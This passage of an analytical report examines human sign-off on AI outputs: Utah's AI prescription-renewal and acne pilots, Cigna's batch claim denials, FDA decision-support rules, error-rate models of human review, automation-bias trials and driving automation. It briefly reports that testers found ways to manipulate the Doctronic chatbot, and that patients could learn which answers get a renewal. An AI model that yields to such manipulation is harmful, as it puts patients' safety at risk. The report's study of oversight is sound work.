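That would help the chemist who chose molecule 31 to spare the heart, because her reasons for rejecting the other forty-nine are the best evidence of her judgement. But such reasons would also be easy to fake. A model can write forty-nine plausible ones in a minute, and a trusted timestamp would prove only the time at which somebody saved them. A court would need the original session to know whether the reasons were hers.

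An employer with a weak claim would rather not have a record of the original session, and it can generally delete its logs on a routine schedule until it expects a lawsuit.

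## Sign-off: what a clinician's approval is for

The Ohio doctor's forty renewals are much better documented than the chemist's idea, because the clinic's software stores the doctor's name and the time of each click. It is less obvious what her approval achieved.

A clinician's sign-off serves three purposes. It applies her medical judgement, if she looks closely enough to notice, for example, that a patient's kidneys are getting worse. It satisfies licensing law, which lets only certain professionals prescribe. It also makes her answerable for the decision. One click normally achieves all three, so regulators have rarely had to ask which of them they cared about.

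Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles prescription renewals in Utah, treats approval as separate from clinical judgement. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics (2026), it wrote that renewing a blood pressure drug a patient has taken for two years "doesn't require much clinical judgement", but "still requires review and approval". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) largely disagrees. It told the state that every refill calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. If the company is right, a state could stop requiring doctors to review routine renewals with little loss of safety, as long as somebody still answers for mistakes. The board's view implies that the doctor's judgement is the main thing patients get from the approval.

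### Advice that a clinician could check

Federal device law relies on the clinician's judgement. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and must address its recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

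The exemption depends on what the maker offers the doctor, not on whether she uses it. A drafting system that displays the last dose, the kidney results and the guideline behind each draft could qualify even if she never looks at them. The FDA denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to check the reasons. But renewing a tablet isn't urgent, and the FDA's test doesn't take into account that the clinic's queue leaves the doctor only sixteen seconds.

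The FDA loosened its reading of the exemption on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. One concern was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

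A list made the doctor choose, whereas she can approve a single draft with a click. The new condition is odd for a renewal because the doctor is supposed to judge whether only one option is appropriate. She could continue the drug, change the dose or stop it. In practice the software's maker will make that judgment first, and the FDA will see it only if the agency checks.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

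Patients also depend on a doctor's sign-off when an insurer refuses to pay. At many American insurers, a doctor must make the decision to reject a treatment as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 ProPublica reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was on a list of those that Cigna thought justified the procedure. The mismatches went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening any patient's file.

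Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, which took about a hundred hours in total. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, less than the doctor in Ohio did. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that fifty denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, matches codes without using AI, and runs only after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Cigna is partly right, since comparing two codes takes no medical training and a doctor who spent ten minutes on each mismatch would often reach the same answer. But in that case the doctor added only a signature, and the requirement was for a doctor's judgement about the patient. A denial after treatment can also do harm, because the patient gets the bill and may skip the test next time.

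This is a clear case of gaming the rule. A licensed doctor approved every denial, so Cigna could point to the required signature. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action over the practice go ahead.

California's legislature responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances. The statute covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's argument that it had only matched codes wouldn't help an insurer now. It also covers reviews after treatment.

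SB 1120 specifies what a doctor must consider but sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many cases one doctor may decide in an hour. In principle this is better than a time rule, since a simple case may need only a minute. If a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a case, the timestamps alone would prove that the doctor hadn't considered the patient's history. A violation would be harder to prove if an insurer had a model summarize each file in four lines and gave its doctors forty seconds to read each summary. Those doctors could truthfully say they had considered everything the law requires, and a regulator would have to show, file by file, that the summaries left something out. The law also doesn't cover the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through a job, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating them.

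SB 1120 still lets software approve care alone. That makes sense for insurers, because a wrong approval mostly costs them money. A wrongly approved prescription, however, can put the patient in hospital, and Utah has been testing whether software can be trusted to approve prescriptions.

### Doctronic's renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for a limited time to gather evidence. Its contract with Doctronic is published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although both sides signed it in October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January 2026, on the day the FDA loosened its guidance. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had let an AI system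 legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against prescription records in the Surescripts network and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the medicine is working. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. If a case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient or the pharmacist asks, a doctor takes over.

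The approved list held about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Under the contract, a Utah doctor would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. Doctors would check renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reached the pharmacy, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Two hundred and fifty patients across 190 drugs averages little more than one per drug, and common drugs would account for most of them. The office later tightened this condition. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 reviewed prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If a harm never appears in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or one patient in 83.

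Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results that the state published in May 2026 for the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the rest, between six and seven of the original 100, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more.

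The state's data sheet also gave a higher figure. In 97% of the cases that the system marked for renewal, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors approved, they would probably have objected to some. Slides that Utah prepared for the medical board give a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other.

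That is a good result for the software, but Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each case only on the information the system had gathered. If the system never received last week's kidney test, the reviewer wouldn't have seen it either, and the two would have agreed. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected more generally that agreement rates don't by themselves establish that the tool is safe to use alone.

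The contract lists agreement between doctors and the system as a measure but sets no minimum. The state set one for Legion Health, another company in the programme, which must reach more than 98% in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% is below both thresholds.

About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases in which doctors and the system disagreed as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had also found ways to manipulate the chatbot. The office replied that its guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent anyone from obtaining controlled substances. This addresses the fear that someone will talk the system into supplying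 opioids, but it doesn't quite address the more ordinary problem of patients learning which answers get a renewal and giving those. Patients can lie to doctors too, but with a chatbot they can practice at any hour, as often as they like.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, so a doctor was approving every renewal. The contract ran until October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision by the office.

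### Whose name is on it

After the first stage, most renewals take effect without a doctor reading them first, but every renewal still carries a doctor's name. The Utah office says a licensed physician signs each refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system. The doctor therefore approves once a procedure that the system applies thousands of times.

The office also promises in its FAQ that every agreement names professionals who carry responsibility, and that the licensing standards that apply to them "are untouched". But under Doctronic's contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a provider who had no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal was to be "the named prescriber". The FAQ lists later changes to the contract, but none to this clause.

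There is a case for the waiver, because disciplining a doctor over a renewal they never saw would make them a scapegoat. But with the waiver, the doctor's name on a renewal means much less than the public might assume, because the system supplies the judgement and the state has waived the licensing rule. The name now serves only to give patients somebody to sue, and they keep their ordinary rights to sue both the doctor and the company. The state also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or to insure themselves.

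Four months after launch, staff at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that Doctronic's posted terms included a clause stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on claims of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office was right to propose deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, but patients had been accepting those terms since January.

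### The standard that ordinary doctors meet

The medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter on 20 April asking for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This was true, but the board was objecting to what would follow. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the same point in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) about pilots of this kind, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

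Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticizes Utah in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Health Affairs Forefront, 2026) for giving a machine an authority that people earn through years of training and examinations. He compares this to American medicine before states agreed on what a doctor must know, and wants national standards that an AI system has to meet before it treats anyone. He says companies now write their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator and study safety later. The Utah office says that it and the licensing division must approve every benchmark, but this only partly answers him, because Doctronic's benchmarks had no numbers.

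Bressman also thinks the system counts as a device under the FDA's own guidance. The decision-support exemption can hardly apply when no professional reads the recommendation before it takes effect. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA had not commented publicly when Bressman wrote in April.

The state makes its best argument in the May memorandum, where staff asked what information doctors use when they renew a prescription. In many practices, they wrote, a covering doctor clears a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records without a doctor's approval. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would therefore hold it to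 a standard that several accepted ways of refilling prescriptions don't meet.

The example of the Ohio doctor and her sixteen seconds supports the state's argument. But the memorandum concedes that precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, so its main comparison rests on a habit that is recognized but not measured. It also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have something the chatbot lacks, such as a face-to-face conversation or a physical examination. It adds that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's whole business.

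The memorandum is inconsistent about the drug list. Staff recommended only encouraging patients to share their records, partly because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet a few pages later they proposed requiring current laboratory values for patients on three blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone. All four drugs were on the list, as was flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, until the office removed it. The board's doctors had been right to worry about some of these drugs.

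The comparison also doesn't settle what a state should do. If doctors clear queues of renewal requests without reviewing them, a state could let software do the same, or it could limit the queues. The case for the software is stronger for people who would otherwise get no renewal. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they may not have a careful doctor as an alternative. The state has said it lacks robust evidence of benefits, so it is still unknown whether the pilot helps them.

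### From renewals to new prescriptions

A prescription renewal at least starts from a doctor's earlier decision. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that Utah had authorized its AI to make the first decision, for adults with mild to moderate acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) also quotes an earlier remark by Bressman about the renewals, that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

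ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the process. A patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes receives a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system may prescribe only the kinds of creams and gels that dermatologists try first. It must turn away severe cases, minors and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

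For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the system prescribes by itself, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a doctor. To advance to each new stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

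The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy seems to have learned from Doctronic. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026), two doctors read every early case, so the state will know how often doctors disagree with each other as well as how often they question the AI. The agreement also sets a pass mark and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The office checks the terms before launch.

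The doctor's review does a different job at each stage. A doctor who reviews a prescription before it is issued can stop a bad one. If the review comes afterwards, the patient may have been using the cream for a week, so the review can protect only later patients. Under monthly sampling, doctors will see only one in ten routine prescriptions. For acne creams this is probably an acceptable trade, since most mistakes mean irritated skin and a wasted month.

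The trade-off would be much worse for blood thinners, where one missed warning sign can be fatal, yet Doctronic's contract ends in the same kind of monthly sample. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warned in March of "scope creep", meaning that a company can change an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original faced. Utah's programme has grown in a similar way, though openly and with a separate review for each company. It went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before any system had finished the stage in which doctors check every renewal.

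## Does a human check improve the result?

An AI system that drafts prescriptions makes some mistakes, and so does the doctor who checks them. Suppose the system gets a share e of its drafts wrong. The doctor catches and corrects a wrong draft with probability d, and she wrongly overturns a correct one with probability f. After her review, the error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the mistakes she missed, and the second is the mistakes she introduced. Review improves the result only if their total is below e, which happens when e is greater than f/(d + f).

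Suppose the Ohio doctor catches half of the wrong drafts and spoils one correct draft in a hundred, so d is 50% and f is 1%. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, her review cuts the error rate to 3.45%. If only 0.5% are wrong, her review raises it to about 1.25%, because in every 10,000 drafts she fixes 25 and spoils about 100. She breaks even when about 2% of the drafts are wrong. A doctor who caught 90% of the wrong drafts and spoiled only one correct draft in a thousand would break even at about 0.1%.

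Improving the software therefore makes the same doctor less useful even if she works as well as before, and she may work less well, because people searching images miss more targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same tendency, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as a shift in how much evidence a searcher wants before reporting a target. If this is right, people who miss more errors also raise fewer false alarms, so f in the formula would fall along with d, and the break-even point might not move much.

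### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. If a missed error is a hundred times worse than a spoiled draft, the break-even error rate falls from about 2% to about 0.02%, and the doctor's review is worth having even with very good software. A difference that large is plausible when the missed error is a dangerous dose and the spoiled draft only leads to a phone call to the clinic, but less plausible when the doctor spoils the draft by wrongly refusing a blood thinner.

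Harm also depends on how many applications an agency receives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that if AI triples that number and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

Some reviewers see only the cases that the software is unsure about, and in those e can be very high. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 76 of them wrongly, so e was 62%, far above any realistic break-even point. A clinic that sends doctors only doubtful drafts may therefore gain from review even when the average draft is excellent. However, the doctors never see the mistakes that the system is confident about.

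The person and the machine may also make the same mistake. When an error comes from a test result that neither has seen, d is zero however carefully the doctor reads. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the doctor's would then badly understate the risk of a missed error.

The formula also doesn't cover people who set out to fool the system. The testers who manipulated Doctronic's chatbot looked for an input that worked, and a patient who finds one can use it every month. An error rate measured on honest patients is therefore a poor guide to how often the system will err when patients try to fool it.

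### Clinicians, models, and both together

The most useful trials score the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists in France. They read written cases and could name up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, they included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. Those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 after giving their own answer reached 57.5%, but GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

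Clinicians switched to the right answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Wrong suggestions from GPT-5 made only one of 69 initially correct answers incorrect.

The counts give a rough value for f. GPT-5 was right in at most 247 cases, and the clinicians kept a wrong answer in 93 of them, so f was above a third. With f that high, the break-even point is above 25% even for a reviewer who catches every mistake, and GPT-5 was wrong less than 23% of the time. The arrangement differed from sign-off, though, because the clinicians made their own diagnosis before considering a second opinion, whereas the Ohio doctor starts from a draft that takes effect if she clicks. She is probably less likely than they were to reject good advice and more likely to accept bad advice.

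An earlier trial had a better result for doctors and AI working together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. Seventy US physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored close to 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it, though the researchers graded only 30 of its answers. The trial was prompted by *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a version of GPT-4 that didn't make these comparisons. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

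Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, show the same pattern across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most of them on AI that predates chatbots. Combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of −0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments combinations gained 0.46 where the human was stronger and lost 0.54 where the AI was. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

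In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis with experiments on generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses agree, even though they share almost no experiments and cover different generations of AI.

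The first figure is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system, and it favours doing so. The second is relevant to a legislature deciding whether a doctor must approve the AI's work, and it suggests that her approval may lower accuracy where the AI performs better than she does. However, most of these experiments involve people doing a task with AI, and few test a person who only approves or refuses its work.

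### Breast screening

Breast screening provides evidence from real patients. In many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, so a health service can replace one of them with AI and still have a human check. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI sent the riskier examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard double reading, and both methods correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Cancers surfaced between screenings in 1.55 women per thousand with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for AI being no worse. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and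 clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that nobody measured deaths from breast cancer.

A radiologist still looked at every image in Sweden. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial in which AI cleared the low-risk examinations by itself and radiologists read only about a third. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per thousand women, but more healthy women were also recalled for further tests. Total recalls rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the trial's standard, according to a summary on cancer.fr.

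The British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* simulated the use of AI as the second reader for 50,000 women, with 22 human readers settling the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct recalls, in women whose cancer appeared before or at their next screening.

Those errors are hard to avoid or notice because nobody could confirm the cancer until months or years after the arbitrator looked at the image. Among 2,001 cancers in the UK data described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, radiologists found 876 at the first screening, 336 appeared before the next screening, and 789 were found at the next screening. Some of the later cancers may not have existed at the first screening.

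### Following wrong advice

Automation bias lowers d. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These numbers probably overstate the effect in a clinic, because real products are wrong far less often and no patient depended on the ratings, but they show that long experience doesn't prevent automation bias.

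Reviewers can also miss what the AI fails to mention. Ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The sample is small and contained an unusual number of AI errors, but this kind of failure is especially worrying for sign-off because a missing warning, unlike a wrong dose, does not appear on the screen for the doctor to check.

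Training doesn't fully protect people from AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. About 70% of each group chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course may still have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

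The doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice, while the French specialists ignored good advice. This may be partly because the French doctors had already committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites work showing that over-reliance on computer marks is stronger when the marks appear with the image than when they appear after the reader has decided. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second doctor who has seen the first doctor's opinion could therefore be misled in the same way.

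### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may get worse at the job if they rarely do it unaided. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that adopted software to mark possible growths on live colonoscopy video. Before adoption, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of their unaided procedures. In the three months after adoption, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did with the software switched off (summarized in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

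The study compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the question more directly by following 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used such software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, it was no better than when they started.

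The Norwegian result weakens the case that doctors lose skill, but doesn't rule it out. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures each in the last phase. The trial also used a different measure from the Polish one, and the software hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Reviewing drafts probably erodes skill more than using the software in colonoscopy does, because the colonoscopist still performs the whole procedure, while the Ohio doctor no longer writes the prescription.

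### What makes a review work, and what it costs

The most obvious requirement for a useful check is time. According to *For the record*, a review of AI in medical note-taking, clinicians who edited notes drafted by speech-recognition software cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is an easy case, because drafts that bad give a reviewer plenty to catch. Omissions were still hard to spot, and in a simulation clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per note. At that pace, the Ohio doctor's forty renewals would take three hours instead of eleven minutes.

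Giving the reviewer information that doesn't contain the AI's conclusion also helps. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw only the evidence the AI had collected did better when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Other forms of help did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. For renewals, this suggests showing the doctor the kidney test and the last three doses before she sees the draft.

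She would then be judging the case herself, which gives up much of the time the AI saved and can also reduce accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who used the AI first spent about a minute less per case than those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Transcripts suggested that when doctors answered first and pasted in their answers, those answers influenced the AI's analysis, despite its instructions to work the case out separately.

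Changing only the display has helped less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants using a new interface for checking the work of AI agents spotted errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate. That may be worse than no change when a person has to sign off on the work, because a more confident reviewer has less reason to check again. In a radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians did not measurably improve when given the AI's plain answer or its list of five possible diagnoses. Warnings are easy to add, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that non-experts who read one in a simulated medical task picked up less of the AI's bias.

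An employer can also plant errors. A clinic could add deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and tell the doctor afterwards which ones she approved. Psychologists call these probe trials and have tested them because most other remedies do little to stop people missing rare targets. Planting one wrong draft for every twenty real ones adds 5% to the doctor's work, and the clinic has to be certain that no planted draft reaches a pharmacy. The clinic can then estimate d, the share of errors she catches, which it can't do from its ordinary records. If she catches 50 out of 100 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

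A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its conditions for real oversight that reviewers under a throughput target can override the system without hurting their careers. If a clinic ranks a doctor by renewals per hour, each refusal means a phone call and a lower ranking for her. Removing the target would reduce the clinic's output, and some of the extra refusals would be mistaken, so f would rise too. Bastani and Cachon's analysis, which *Flow-by-Flow* cites, shows that employers have to pay supervisors more to stay alert when the system they watch makes fewer errors.

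In a simulated clinic described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed patients but gave no individual medical advice until a primary care physician authorised it. The supervising physicians strongly preferred the AI's consultations to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction. But every group was supervised, so the study can't show how much supervision improved the advice.

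### Rare disasters

People who want to keep human review can reasonably reply that trials measure average accuracy and miss disasters that are too rare to show up or haven't happened yet. One large trial illustrates the difficulty, although in it the AI checked the clinician. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result favoured the AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. By one estimate, detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

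The formula also treats every error as separate, but an AI system's errors often share a cause. A faulty software update that misreads milligrams as micrograms harms everyone on that drug, whereas a tired doctor's slip harms one patient. Suppose a hurried reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the fault in any one draft, and reviewers notice independently. If doctors read every draft, the chance that at least one has noticed after 100 affected patients is above 99%. If they read one draft in ten, as in the last stage of Utah's pilots, it is about 40%. The formula leaves out this benefit of review, that one reviewer who notices the fault can protect every later patient.

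The evidence that a human check improves the result is mixed. *Confirmation bias* reports that Liu and colleagues tested people working with AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had trained on, and the teams did no better than the AI alone. A commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was used in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians hadn't recognized how bad it was because each saw its alerts one patient at a time.

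Human review is therefore better at catching errors that are obvious in a single case, such as a tenfold dose or a drug for the wrong patient, than at catching a system that is slightly wrong about thousands of people. Even the Ohio doctor's sixteen seconds may be enough to catch an obvious error. She also needs a way to get the system stopped, because if she only corrects the draft in front of her, other doctors will keep receiving the same error.

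## Control: when the person in the car is the driver

The doctor can't switch off the clinic's drafting software, but on the way home she can stop the car's driving system by touching the brake. That control makes her the driver under the law. If the car hits a cyclist after steering itself for forty minutes, the police report will name her as the driver.

### Who picks the level

The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in a standard that regulators in many countries have borrowed. At Level 2, the level of the doctor's car, the person has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task under conditions the maker sets, such as slow traffic on a mapped freeway. The person may look away but has to take over when asked. A Level 4 system doesn't need the person as a backup, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.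 A Level 5 system can drive without a backup wherever a person could drive.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road, which has little to do with how well the car drives. Under the SAE standard, a feature's level reflects what its maker designed it to do, so testing can't determine it. A maker can therefore sell an excellent system as Level 2, and the buyer remains the driver. Mercedes-Benz has sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, that worked only on certain freeways. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" works on all kinds of roads, including quiet residential streets, according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026), but it is a Level 2 system, so the Tesla owner has far more responsibility for the car.

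Traffic law generally follows the maker's choice of whether the customer or the system is the driver. The user of a Level 2 system must obey every rule as if driving by hand. Several US states treat a higher-level system as the driver when it is engaged, and some countries hold the company responsible. Juries have more freedom, because they can find that a maker designed a dangerous product even if it left the driving to the customer.

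### She agreed to watch, and she could have braked

When a Level 2 car crashes, carmakers argue that the driver is at fault because she agreed to watch the road and could have braked. This argument is convincing for an ordinary car, but a car that steers itself changes how its driver behaves.

The driver did agree, at least formally. A 2019 Tesla owner had to enable Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of the company's Autopilot system, on the touchscreen while parked. Each time the driver engaged it, the screen displayed an instruction to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. But many drivers seem not to have understood what they were agreeing to. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that among regular users, 53% of those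 with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

Even a driver who understands the agreement may not be able to keep it. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressing a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

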